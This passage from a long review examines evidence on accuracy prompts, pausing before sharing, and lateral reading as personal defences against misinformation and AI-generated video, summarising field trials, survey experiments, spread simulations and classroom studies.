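| Facebook, recent sharers of misinformation | Three weeks | No detectable effect |
| Twitter, recent sharers, everyone assigned to get ads | 8 to 22 days | 3.7% less sharing |
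| Twitter, recent sharers, estimate for those the ads reached | 8 to 22 days | 6.3% less sharing |
| Twitter, people who had not shared any recently | 12 days | No detectable effect |

The two positive Twitter figures describe the same result. Only about 60 percent of the people assigned to the ads received one, so the average across everyone assigned understates the effect on those who did.

The absolute effect on Facebook was very small. Among people who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, the ad lowered the number who shared any in the next hour from about 219 to about 213 per 10,000. That is a drop of 0.057 percentage points, or about one fewer sharer for every 1,750 people prompted. The margin of error runs from one fewer per 1,000 to one fewer per 5,600.

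Over the full three weeks, the estimate for the same group was a fall of 2 per 10,000, with a range from a fall of 5.9 to a rise of 1.9. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a lasting effect as large as the one in the first hour, but it gives no good evidence of one. Lin and Pennycook conclude that each prompt probably does little after the browsing session in which it appears, and that people need frequent reminders. The Twitter experiments support this conclusion, since the effect did not weaken while the ads kept appearing.

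These effects are smaller than the 10 percent found in surveys, partly because many users scroll past ads without reading them. Automatic classifiers and ratings of whole websites also mislabel some posts, which makes any real difference between the groups look smaller. Lin and Pennycook add that small reductions could grow across a network, because a post that one person doesn't share never reaches the followers who would have passed it on.

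Neither platform's trial found a significant drop in the sharing of other content. But on Twitter, the ads did not significantly change the proportion of people's tweets that were low quality, which leaves some doubt about how specific the effect was to low-quality content.

### Reminding oneself

A person who wants to use accuracy prompts as deliberate friction has to supply their own reminders, and none of these experiments tested that. The field trials suggest that the reminders would have to come often and might need to keep changing, as the 50 Twitter videos did. Someone who shares posts out of habit may stop noticing a note on the edge of the screen if it stays the same every day.

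The people most likely to set daily reminders about accuracy may have the least to gain from them. On both platforms, prompts had no detectable effect on users who had not recently shared misinformation, since there was little sharing to prevent. People conscientious enough to set up reminders are more likely to belong to that group.

People also can't easily judge whether the reminder helps them. Arechar and colleagues asked participants how helpful they had found either the accuracy prompt or four literacy tips. In every country, people rated the tips as more helpful, although the prompt had improved their sharing about twice as much. A person choosing between habits by how useful they feel would probably pick the less effective one.

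### Content that people would not doubt

An accuracy prompt can reduce sharing only of content that readers would doubt after thinking about it. Consistent with this, across 15 of Pennycook and Rand's survey experiments, prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines that seemed least accurate. The correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the prompt's effect on sharing it was 0.77.

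Caring about accuracy gives people no reason to withhold a fake clip they are convinced is real. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* (2026), a study of Chinese readers, people were more willing to share a debunked claim when they failed to recognize it as false. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* warns that interventions focused on accuracy may eventually stop working as generative AI advances.

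Participants in a study by Xue and colleagues called 61.5 percent of synthetic clips AI-generated, along with 36.6 percent of real ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people who doubted a clip were at first as willing to share it as everyone else, and that a prompt stops one in ten of these doubters from sharing it. Sharing of synthetic clips would then fall by about 6 percent and sharing of real clips by nearly 4 percent. Prompts reduced the sharing of false text headlines without affecting true ones, but with video, much of the doubt they raise would be about real footage.

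This calculation treats "made with AI" and "false" as the same thing, but they are different. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review, distinguishes an "AI-generated" label, which identifies where content came from, from an accuracy warning, which prompts people to evaluate the claim. Viewers might reject a flawless video of an absurd event because of what they know about the world. The prompt is least likely to help when the footage is convincing and the event is plausible, as with the Riyadh clip.

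There is also reason to expect prompts to do more on synthetic media. Pennycook and Rand found that prompts worked best on the sets of headlines where people's sharing was least discerning to begin with. They argue that emotional or moral content may distract people from accuracy, leaving more for a reminder to correct. If people had mainly been confused about what was true, they reason, prompts should have worked worst on those sets. *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive* (Setionago, 2026) reports on research suggesting that users may respond to emotionally charged AI images before considering whether they are real. A reminder could help then, provided that a second look or a moment's thought gives the viewer some reason for doubt.

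The outlook for accuracy reminders is better with AI-generated text. Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods* discusses an IPIE review in which giving people information in advance worked consistently across studies. That information included short prompts to think about accuracy, explanations of how AI systems produce text, and reminders that these systems make errors, so the result does not show how much the prompts alone contributed. Readers can also compare a written claim with what they already know, whether a person or a machine wrote it, whereas a realistic video looks like direct evidence that the event happened.

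Chan, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-national examination of the effects of accuracy nudges*, came close to testing whether nudges work when people lack the knowledge to judge a post. Participants in Britain, the United States and Hong Kong saw five true and five false social media posts, and two posts of each kind carried a correct "True" or "False" label. The accuracy nudge alone had no direct effect on how accurate people thought the posts were or on their willingness to share them. Combined with a "False" label, it reduced both for false news. The label may have supplied the knowledge, and the nudge may have got people to use it. If so, a personal reminder would work better on a clip that already carries a warning or a fact-check than on one too new to have been checked.

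### Content that people share for fun

Even people who can recognize a fake may not care that it is fake. In Pennycook and Rand's model, a reminder has no effect on someone who doesn't mind sharing a falsehood, as may be the case with a funny animal video.

Some evidence of this comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, in which Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 1,003 people how likely they were to share 16 amusing headlines. Half were true, such as one about the theft of a solid gold toilet, and came with the names of trusted outlets such as the BBC. The other half were false, such as one about the discovery of rare pink bananas, and came with names such as the National Enquirer.

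Participants had a strong clue to which headlines were true, because they rated the outlets behind the true ones as 72 percent trustworthy and those behind the false ones as 28 percent. Yet the control group was as willing to share the false headlines as the true ones, and neither of the two accuracy prompts changed this significantly. One prompt, which asked participants to rate the accuracy of two other headlines, raised discernment by 0.05 points on a six-point scale, with an uncertainty range of −0.16 to 0.25. The average effect in Pennycook and Rand's pooled experiments is equivalent to about 0.19 points. The experiment therefore found no significant benefit for entertaining news, but it was not precise enough to rule out an effect of the usual size.

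Motives matter for serious news too. The American Psychological Association's statement cites research in which paying people to be accurate made them significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, mainly because they accepted more true stories that clashed with their politics. A reminder draws attention to accuracy but, unlike payment, gives people no new reason to want it.

### A direct test on a synthetic video

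The most direct evidence on synthetic media comes from *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes* (Rojas-Constain, 2024), a preregistered experiment with 525 people in Colombia. A random half first judged whether a neutral headline was truthful. Everyone then saw four items in random order: a false headline and a real one about the mpox emergency, an AI-generated video of a dog carrying a baby the way a person would, and a real video of a dog with a baby. Participants said whether they would share each one in private or public channels.

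The prompt significantly reduced willingness to share the false headline, both privately (p = 0.021) and publicly (p = 0.043), but had no significant effect on willingness to share the real headline or the AI-generated video (p = 0.429 and p = 0.300 for the video). The prompted group was slightly more willing to share both videos, though these differences could be due to chance.

Rojas-Constain offers two explanations. The video may have looked so convincing that thinking about accuracy did not reveal it was fake, or people may have found it cute and not minded whether it was real. The experiment cannot distinguish between them, because the headlines and the videos differed in subject and stakes as well as format. Sharing a false claim about mpox could hurt someone, while sharing a fake video of a helpful dog probably won't.

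The sample was also too small to find an effect of the usual size. With about 260 people in each group, and assuming that around 30 percent would share an item without a prompt, the prompt would have to change that figure by roughly eight percentage points to produce a significant result. Pennycook and Rand's average reduction for false headlines was 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is comparable to 3.4 percentage points. So even if prompts work as well on videos as they typically do on headlines, an experiment like this would usually find no significant effect. The positive result for the false headline is also fragile, because it rests on one headline and two of eight comparisons, neither of which would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. And a significant result for the headline and a non-significant one for the video don't establish that the prompt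 affected them differently, which would require comparing the two effects directly.

### What a decisive test would need

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that settles whether accuracy prompts work on synthetic video. It would need several dozen clips about subjects where mistakes matter, such as elections, attacks and health. Xue and colleagues' set of 21 matched pairs of real and synthetic videos shows that researchers can build such a collection. Each clip would also need a text version of its claim. If a prompt reduced sharing of the false text but not the false video, the format would be responsible. If it reduced neither, the cause would more likely be the claim's subject or plausibility.

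Participants who judge whether the clips are real should be separate from those who decide whether to share them, as in the 16-country study. Asking people whether a video is real is itself an accuracy prompt, so a study that asks the same person both questions cannot measure unprompted sharing. Another group could be reminded to ask where the footage came from, to test whether a more specific question works better than a general one. The study would need several thousand human participants. When Peng and colleagues ran their experiment on AI models built to imitate their participants, the prompts improved the models' discernment but had not detectably improved the humans'.

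The clips should appear in a scrolling feed where real footage outnumbers fakes, and the researchers should also report how the sharing of real clips changes. A second session some days later, without a reminder, would show whether any effect lasts. Geissler and colleagues similarly retested their participants after two weeks.

If the inattention account is right, prompts in this experiment should reduce the sharing of synthetic clips that most people doubt when asked about them, and should have almost no effect on synthetic clips that most people believe. If sharing of the believed clips also fell, the prompt would be doing something other than getting people to use what they already know, such as making them warier of video in general. The results for real clips would then show how much less true information people share because of that wariness.

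## Pausing before sharing

A pause adds time or effort between wanting to share something and sharing it. Unlike an accuracy prompt, it doesn't have to involve thinking about truth. Someone who always waits an hour before forwarding a video is pausing, whatever they think about in the meantime. In the best-known experiment on pausing, participants who paused were clearly less willing to share false headlines, but they also had to write an explanation, so the wait may not have caused the effect. When a pause works, it mainly protects other people, because the person who pauses has already seen the fake.

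### A delay, a question or a lesson

Pauses before sharing take three forms. The first is a simple delay, such as the wait before a social media post is published that Frischmann and Benesch (2023) describe in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*. In the second, users are also asked for something, such as a reason to believe the claim. The third is meant to help people judge later posts better. For example, Jahn and colleagues propose showing a short quiz on misinformation rules to users who are about to share.

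People can impose all three kinds of friction on themselves. They can save a clip and decide in the evening whether to share it, ask themselves how they know it is real, or write down a guess and look up the answer later. Jahn and colleagues study friction that users cannot avoid, but people can skip a self-imposed pause. They are most tempted to skip it when they badly want to share.

The length of a delay matters a great deal with synthetic media, because a few seconds of thought are little use against a convincing clip, while a day gives other people time to check it. Furutani, Shibahara and Akiyama (2026), in *The Impact of Micro-level User Interventions on Macro-level Misinformation Spread*, cite estimates that a Twitter post gets half of its engagement within about 80 minutes, while Community Notes, which are crowd-written corrections, appear several days after the post on average.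 Someone who waits overnight will therefore often be too early to see a correction, but will avoid sharing a fake during the period when it spreads fastest. Waiting also delays real news, including urgent warnings, and it improves the decision only if the person looks for new information before sharing.

### Explaining how one knows

Fazio's experiment in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false* tested a delay in which people answered a question before deciding whether to share a headline. The 501 participants, recruited in the United States through an online marketplace for paid tasks, saw 24 political headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true. They first rated their interest in 12 of the headlines, which made those 12 familiar, and then rated how likely they would be to share each of the 24. Before each sharing decision, 241 participants had to explain in writing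 how they knew that the headline was true or false. The other 260 rated their likelihood of sharing without giving an explanation.

| Average willingness to share (1 to 6) | No explanation | After explaining |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| False headlines | 2.11 | 1.79 |
| False headlines, new | 2.16 | 1.74 |
| False headlines, seen before | 2.07 | 1.85 |

The control group was about equally willing to share true and false headlines. Explaining reduced willingness to share false headlines but not true ones, so discernment, the gap between the two, rose from 0.06 to 0.41 points. The percentage of people who said they were likely to share at least one false headline fell from 57 to 39.

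Because the scale starts at 1, the drop from 2.11 to 1.79 is a 29 percent reduction in willingness to share, measured from the minimum. The equivalent figure for accuracy prompts in Pennycook and Rand's pooled experiments was about 10 percent. The comparison is rough, since the headlines differed and this was a single experiment, but a larger effect would make sense because participants had to write an explanation before every decision, while a typical accuracy prompt asks for one rating at the start.

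Fazio suggests three reasons why asking people to explain may have worked. Explaining may have led people to consult what they already knew, the extra time may have let them resist a first impulse, or the request may have made accuracy seem more important. The experiment cannot separate these because no group waited without explaining. It is therefore much stronger evidence for the habit of asking "how do I know this?" than for waiting.

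Asking people how they know something is true may be less useful for video. To explain why a headline is false, they have to draw on knowledge from outside the headline, but someone who has watched a clip of a damaged tower in Riyadh can say they know about the damage because they saw it. Fazio warns that the results may differ when it is less obvious which stories are suspect, and convincing synthetic footage is such a case. Asking where the footage came from would at least direct viewers' attention to something they can't establish from the clip alone.

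The effect was about half as large for false headlines that participants had seen earlier in the session (0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 for new ones). Fazio suggests that repetition may make a claim seem truer, so people find less to object to when they stop. This is a problem for any rule that has people pause only when they are about to share, because a viral clip may reach someone several times before they think of sharing it.

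These figures all measure intentions to share, which can greatly exceed actual sharing. In *Who shares fake news on social media?*, a study of claims about vaccines and infertility in sub-Saharan Africa, 52.1 percent of respondents said they would share a false article on Facebook, but 13.8 percent did when given the chance immediately afterward. Some people a pause appears to stop in a survey would therefore not have shared the item anyway.

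### Noticing anger

A pause can also ask about feelings. Suzuki and Inaba (2025), in *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing*, showed 400 X users in Japan posts about conflict between men and women or between generations. The false posts were written to provoke strong emotion. Participants said whether they would repost each one and then what they would do if a pop-up appeared. Among those who had wanted to share a false post, these proportions still would have:

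| Pop-up | Still willing to share |
|---|---|
| The words "Add comment" | 77.9% |
| A chart of the emotions the post arouses, and a note that it may be intended to provoke | 69.8% |
| The same kind of chart, and a suggestion to imagine followers who always smile at one's posts | 66.3% |

Only the pop-up about smiling followers did significantly better than the plain one. Participants believed 40 to 61 percent of the false posts and 40 to 52 percent of the true ones, so the pop-ups reduced sharing among people who mostly couldn't tell what was false. This is encouraging for defending against synthetic media, because people can notice that a clip has made them furious even if they can't spot fakes.

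A rule against sharing while angry might reduce the sharing of real and fake clips equally and leave discernment unchanged, because real footage makes people angry too. Suzuki and Inaba did not test the pop-ups on emotional true posts. They expect little effect on such posts, since their true posts mostly aroused sadness or anticipation, but real footage of a bombing or a beating could arouse as much anger as a fake.

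The experiment also had no group that answered the question twice without a pop-up, so some people may have changed their answer only because the researchers asked again. Few participants initially wanted to share the false posts, so the percentages describe fewer than 100 decisions.

### A simulation of friction and learning

Evidence for pauses that teach users comes from a computer model. Jahn and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, each with a feed of 15 posts. When a user becomes active, they either publish something new or reshare a post from their feed, with equal probability. Each post is scored for quality and for how engaging it is, and users normally favor engaging posts. Friction stops some users from resharing. Users who encounter friction may also learn from it and then favor high-quality posts instead.

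Friction alone reduced the number of posts without raising their average quality, but a little friction combined with learning raised it. When friction blocked one reshare in ten, average quality reached 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1 if users applied the lesson half the time, and 0.47 if they always did, an increase of more than a third. Blocking more reshares brought no further gain, because users need to be able to share to apply what they have learned.

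These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assigns quality and engagement independently and blocks reshares at random, so friction alone could not remove bad posts faster than good ones. Real people who pause might drop the posts they doubt, which would make friction more effective than it was in the model. The assumption about learning, however, is too favorable, because users who have learned can see a post's quality directly, and people can't do that with a convincing fake. Even in the best case, the correlation between quality and popularity was only 0.139.

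The published version, *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2025), calls its simulations preliminary and proposes a field experiment. The University of Copenhagen's *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* (2025) described that experiment as the next step. For now, the model mainly illustrates that people who pause without any way to judge a clip will share less, but what they do share will be no more accurate. The same applies to personal habits of pausing.

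### Who a pause protects

People might change their minds about a clip if they have to explain how they know it is real, but Fazio measured willingness to share, not belief. The people who clearly benefit from a pause are the contacts who never receive the clip and everyone they would have sent it to.

A simple calculation shows how large this benefit could be. Let R be the average number of new viewers that each viewer brings in by sharing. Most viewers share nothing, so R can be below 1 even if a few of them have thousands of followers. One initial viewer leads to R more, who lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the total settles at:

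1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

With R at 0.90, a fake reaches 10 people for each initial viewer. If pausing makes everyone share 10 percent less, R falls to 0.81 and the fake reaches about 5.3 people. The audience nearly halves because each prevented share also prevents the shares that would have followed. If only a fifth of viewers pause, R falls to 0.882 and the fake reaches about 8.5 people.

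The same arithmetic applies to one person's habit. With R at 0.90, each viewer leads, directly or indirectly, to an average of nine later viewers. If a typical viewer becomes 10 percent less likely to share, each fake they see therefore reaches 0.9 fewer people on average, even if nobody else changes. Pausing makes no difference to the spread if the person never shares anything.

Small changes have this much effect only when R is slightly below 1. Above 1, the sum has no limit, and the fake spreads until it runs short of people who haven't seen it. The standard equation for the final size of an epidemic, which assumes that people mix at random, can roughly estimate how far it spreads. The table assumes that everyone shares 10 percent less.

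| R before | R after | Reach before | Reach after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 2.0 people | 1.8 people | 9% |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 10 people | 5.3 people | 47% |
| 1.50 | 1.35 | 58% of the population | 47% of the population | 19% |
| 3.00 | 2.70 | 94% of the population | 92% of the population | 3% |

Pausing before sharing could halve the audience of a moderately successful fake but barely affect one that spreads very easily. If each share of a fake leads to an average of 1.5 more shares (an R of 1.5), people would have to share it a third less to keep it from spreading widely.

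More realistic simulations give smaller benefits than the best case in the table. Furutani and colleagues modeled the spread of misinformation through a real network of 14,991 Twitter users, starting from a well-connected account that posted only low-credibility links. They used survey experiments, including Fazio's, to estimate that nudges reduce willingness to share by 14 percent. In the model, nudging every user reduced the number of people the misinformation spread to by only about 5 to 10 percent. Adding advance warnings and corrective notes brought the reduction to about 18 percent. For more contagious items, even a 20 to 30 percent reduction required interventions that cut willingness to share by over 60 percent.

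The simulation relies on old data, with a follower network from 2017 and sharing records from 2010. The researchers also estimated how contagious posts are from relatively large cascades, so the model describes widely shared posts better than ordinary ones, although widely shared fakes matter most. In practice, far fewer than all users would pause before sharing.

The calculation also fails when an algorithm supplies the viewers. Suppose a platform recommends a fake video to 100,000 people regardless of how often they share it, and each viewer brings in another 0.1 viewers on average by sharing. The video reaches about 111,000 people. If everyone shares 10 percent less, it still reaches about 110,000. In reality, recommendations often depend on what users do. Jahn and colleagues note that likes and shares both help determine which posts a platform promotes, so a pause should come before any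 reaction, because a like alone may still help spread the fake.

In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) give indirect evidence that recommendations matter. They fitted a model to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022 and simulated two interventions on user behavior (accuracy prompts and advance warnings about manipulation) and a switch to a chronological feed. The chronological feed did more than either behavioral intervention to broaden the range of accounts people engaged with and reduce the separation between audiences. However, the model did not track false content, so the results don't show how far a fake would have spread.

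### The habit that pausing has to replace

For many people, sharing is already a habit. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) explain in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* that habits form when people repeat a rewarded action in a particular setting until cues in that setting trigger it automatically. On social media, the rewards are likes and comments. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, people willingly spread claims they know are false when they expect social rewards.

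Ceylan and colleagues ran four studies in which 2,476 participants chose whether to share headlines by pressing a simulated Facebook button. The 15 percent with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the false headlines shared. Habitual sharers were also more willing than others to share headlines that conflicted with their own politics, which suggests they were paying limited attention to content. In the last study, the researchers used rewards to train participants to share particular kinds of headlines, and participants kept doing so after the rewards stopped.

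The 30 to 40 percent figure partly reflects how much people share overall. One of the two measures of habit was how often people had shared in the past, and people who share more of everything will share more false headlines. Earlier research that Ceylan and colleagues cite found that people who shared more false news also tended to share more true news (a correlation of 0.73 in one study).

In the second of four studies by Ceylan and colleagues, rating the accuracy of headlines before deciding whether to share them made participants more discerning on average. The study found no evidence that this benefit depended on the strength of their habits. Ceylan and colleagues claimed from this study that considering accuracy does not deter habitual sharers, which would mean that a pause to think fails with the people who need it most. Transparent Replications' *Report #12*, a 2025 evaluation by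 a project that checks psychology papers, found that the data do not support this claim. The results are compatible with habitual sharers improving as much as everyone else.

Transparent Replications found other faults in the study:

- The researchers did not screen out careless respondents, who would tend to look like habitual sharers with poor discernment.
- One of the four questions about sharing habits mistakenly asked about reading news.
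- Results for people with weak habits were predictions for a score of 0.87, on a scale whose lowest possible score was 1.

Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious these problems are. They say that the results hold without the faulty question and in other statistical models, and that they have replicated them many times. The evaluators examined only the second study thoroughly, though they noticed some of the same problems in the others. It remains plausible that people often share out of habit, but the exact percentages are less certain.

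The most worrying item on the questionnaire for someone trying to pause is the one about starting to share news before realizing it. A person who agrees with that statement will often miss the moment to pause. They may do better to change their settings, for instance by logging out after each visit or installing an app that interrupts them.

### Whether people keep pausing

People may learn to click through a pause that they see every day. In the Japanese experiment, two-thirds or more of would-be sharers continued past the pop-ups even the first time they saw them, and the experiment did not follow anyone over time. The longer-term data comes from apps that people install to interrupt their own phone use.

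One such app, one sec, interrupts users when they try to open an app they have chosen to restrict. It shows a message, makes them wait briefly and offers to cancel. In a six-week study of 280 users, people gave up on 36 percent of their attempts. *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app* replicated the earlier findings with 1,039 users over an average of 13 weeks, and up to a year for some. A pause that people choose can evidently keep working for months. But these users had installed the app because they wanted to cut down, and those who tired of it could remove it.

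A randomized trial gives firmer evidence that such interruptions change behavior. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* describes a test of the app Wellspent, which showed a full-screen reminder after an interval users chose, such as ten minutes on Instagram. The app reduced their social media use by about 29 minutes a day.

Neither app was tested on pausing before sharing, which has a less visible benefit than closing Instagram. People who close Instagram can see at once that they have time back, whereas those who hold back a clip give up the likes it might have earned and seldom find out whether it was fake.

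Ceylan and colleagues' account of habits implies that a lasting pause needs a stable cue, many repetitions and some reward. The share button provides the cue, but frequent sharers already respond to it by sharing. Everyone else would struggle to get enough repetitions, because someone who shares one clip a week has only about 50 chances a year to practice. The reward would have to come from outside the platform unless platforms changed what they reward, for example by adding trust buttons, as some have proposed. Keeping a list of clips they held back and checking later which ones proved false would give people some reward and help them learn from the pause.

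Making the pause automatic also creates a problem. People act on habit with little attention to the consequences, so a person could learn to count to ten and then share anyway. The useful habit is to begin a check, such as asking where the footage came from, though judging the answer still takes thought.

To find out whether pausing can become a habit, researchers would have to follow people for months and record each time they were about to share something. One group would practice a specific rule with reminders, another would use an app that imposes a delay, and a control group would get neither. The researchers would then withdraw the reminders and the app. If the first group kept pausing, and said they did so without having to remember, they would have formed a habit. The app group's results would show whether an imposed delay teaches people to pause or works only while it is in place.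 The researchers would also need to know which of the shared clips were synthetic or false, because people might keep pausing and still share the same fakes.

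## Checking what other sources say

When a pause doesn't settle whether a post is true, the best-studied way to find outside evidence is lateral reading, which means leaving the page to see what other sources say about it. After a few hours of lessons, students do this far more often and judge websites better, although many still reach the wrong conclusion. Advice to simply search the web is riskier, because in five experiments searching made people more likely to believe false news articles.

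### How fact-checkers read

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 academic historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. One task began with an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that paying Danish-style wages in the United States would raise food prices and cost jobs. According to its About page, the site was a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit research organization. In fact, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels was behind both. One fact-checker worked this out in just over two minutes:

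1. She left the article after six seconds and opened the institute's own site in a new tab.
2. She found the institute's description of itself unhelpful, so she searched for its name.
3. She skipped the first four results and chose an entry on the site SourceWatch, which listed the institute among several front groups that the firm had created.
4. She followed the entry's citation to a radio story, in which a New York Times reporter described visiting the institute and seeing no sign that it had an office.
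5. Only then did she return to the original article.

All ten fact-checkers traced the site to the firm, in about three and a half minutes on average. Six of the ten historians and 40 percent of the students also did, but they took six to seven minutes. The researchers had to prompt most people in both of these groups to find out who was behind the site.

The historians and students mostly read vertically, staying on the page and judging it by its content and appearance. In another task, participants compared articles about bullying by two pediatricians' organizations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a splinter group with a few hundred members, which broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker rated the Academy's site more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't commit to either, and 60 percent of the students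 chose the splinter group. Seven historians remarked on the references at the end of its article, which made it look scholarly.

Many schools and libraries teach vertical reading as a checklist. The CRAAP test is a long list of questions about a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. In Stanford University's *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility* (2017), Wineburg complains that such materials suit the web as it was around 2001. Anyone can now produce a professional layout, a list of references or a .org address, and AI makes this even easier. Searching a video for visual flaws is also a kind of vertical reading, because the viewer judges the clip only by what is in it.

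Fact-checkers sometimes took longer than students. They averaged 2 minutes 8 seconds to find out who had paid the legal fees in a California lawsuit over teacher tenure, while students averaged 1 minute 42 seconds. But the fact-checkers scored 3.6 out of 4 for the quality of their answers and sources, compared with 2.3 for the students. They spent the extra time reading the search results before choosing one, a habit that Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint. One fact-checker studied the list for nearly 20 seconds, passed over three results from an organization that had backed the lawsuit, and opened news reports and Wikipedia instead.

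This study was small, and it doesn't establish that lateral reading caused the fact-checkers' success, since they also knew a great deal about which outlets to trust. Two of the historians worked much as the fact-checkers did, and a larger sample might have narrowed the gap between the groups. Two of the three tasks involved organizations whose names hid their agendas, and looking up an organization is an especially good way to uncover a hidden agenda.

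The educator Mike Caulfield turned the method into an everyday routine called SIFT. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) lists its four steps: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. The last three give the person something useful to do after stopping. Someone who saw the fake video of the damaged tower in Riyadh would find out who had posted it, read news reports about the attack, and look for the earliest copy of the clip, perhaps with a reverse image search. One of these checks may be enough, since a person who learns from good reporting that the tower is undamaged doesn't need to know who posted the video.

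### What lessons achieve

The largest of three teaching trials took place in the high schools of one Midwestern school district. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) compared 271 students who had six 50-minute lessons on evaluating online sources with 228 who had only their usual government classes. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) reports that the students who had the lessons doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites, but still earned only half of the possible points. Wineburg and colleagues had tried an earlier version of the lessons on 441 students. They learned mainly to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly, so they gave more of the time to lateral reading.

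Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) ran a similar trial in a college civics course, reported in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*. The same four instructors taught 136 students who had six class sessions and three homework assignments on fact-checking, and 94 who had neither. Afterward, every student judged how much to trust four items and explained why. This table shows how many both checked other sources and reached the right verdict.

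| Item | With the lessons | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| News story | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Photograph | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Health or science article | 24.3% | 0% |
| Post or video from an interest group | 14.2% | 1.2% |

The lessons clearly helped, but 39 percent of the students who had them did not succeed on any item. The true success rates may be a little higher, because students who checked other sources without mentioning it in their explanation got no credit.

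A third trial helps explain why so many students fell short. Getting people to check other sources appears to be easier than getting them to judge what they find. In *Lateral reading*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added four one-hour modules to an online nutrition course and tested 87 students before and after. In one question, students had to decide whether a website that disputes the scientific consensus on climate change was trustworthy, and were told they could search elsewhere. Before the modules, 3 of the 87 looked at another source. Afterward, 67 did. Of those, 36 raised sound doubts about the site, and the other 31 either trusted it anyway or rejected it for irrelevant reasons.

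Average scores in the nutrition course rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. The trial had no comparison group, so some of that gain could have come from taking a similar test twice. The modules used food examples while the test covered social and political subjects, so students could at least apply the skill to new topics.

These trials provide little direct evidence about synthetic media. Researchers ran them before AI video became convincing, and most of the test items were websites or articles with an identifiable publisher, though a few were photographs. In the high school trial, students saw a picture from an unknown user that supposedly showed how the Fukushima nuclear disaster had affected plants and flowers. They were meant to recognize that an anonymous post gave them too little information to judge its credibility, which is equally true of an anonymous video.

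### Whether people do it on their own

None of the three trials shows that students kept up the practice. The college students took their final test about two weeks after the last lesson, and the high school students took theirs by the end of the same semester. Brodsky and colleagues leave open whether the gains last and whether students check things outside class.

Students' own reports are not enough to establish whether they check other sources. Before the college lessons, students reported doing so for schoolwork between "sometimes" and "often". Yet in the first test, only 7 percent of them checked other sources and reached the right verdict on at least one of the four items.

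People rarely check other sources, even just after being told how. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022), British participants saw a single Facebook post about science, could search elsewhere for as long as they liked, and rated how scientifically valid the post was. Some first saw a pop-up that explained lateral reading and click restraint. In the first experiment, 20 percent of the people who saw the pop-up and then a post from an unfamiliar source reported using both techniques. When the source was one that most people trusted, only 6.7 percent did. Checking trusted sources less often is an efficient use of effort, but it would leave people exposed to a fake that a trusted outlet had shared by mistake.

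In the second experiment, all the sources were unfamiliar to most participants. Panizza and colleagues offered some participants double their small fee for a correct answer.

| Second experiment | Judged the post correctly |
|---|---|
| No help | 64.6% |
| Pop-up | 66.2% |
| Payment for accuracy | 71.2% |
| Pop-up and payment | 72.9% |

The pop-up's effect on this measure could be due to chance, though the pop-up slightly improved a finer score that also reflected how definite people's answers were. Payment helped more. People who could earn extra spent longer on the post (a median of 48 seconds, compared with 33) and were more likely to use the techniques. Many people apparently have some ability to check a claim but need a reason to do it, and they aren't paid for correct answers outside an experiment.

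### Five experiments in which searching backfired

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when untrained people look up a news story, in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. Between late 2019 and late 2021, they collected popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality American news sites. A panel of professional fact-checkers rated each article, and members of the public judged whether its central claim was true, false/misleading, or impossible to determine.

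In studies 1 and 5, the researchers randomly assigned participants either to search online before judging an article or to judge it without being asked to search. In studies 2, 3 and 4, participants judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. The table shows how searching changed the share of people who called an article true, in percentage points.

| Study | Articles | False articles | True articles |
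|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 48 hours old | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Up to 48 hours old | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3 | Same as study 2, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | About COVID-19, up to 72 hours old | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| 5 | Up to 72 hours old | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the first four studies, belief in false articles rose by a relative 18 to 22 percent from a baseline of about a third of participants. In Study 2, 17.6 percent of those who had correctly called an article false or misleading switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false or misleading".

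Study 3 gives little reason to hope that waiting will solve the problem. Journalists and fact-checkers had had months to respond to the articles before participants searched, yet searching still increased belief in them. Aslett and colleagues note that most false stories are never fact-checked, which may be one reason.

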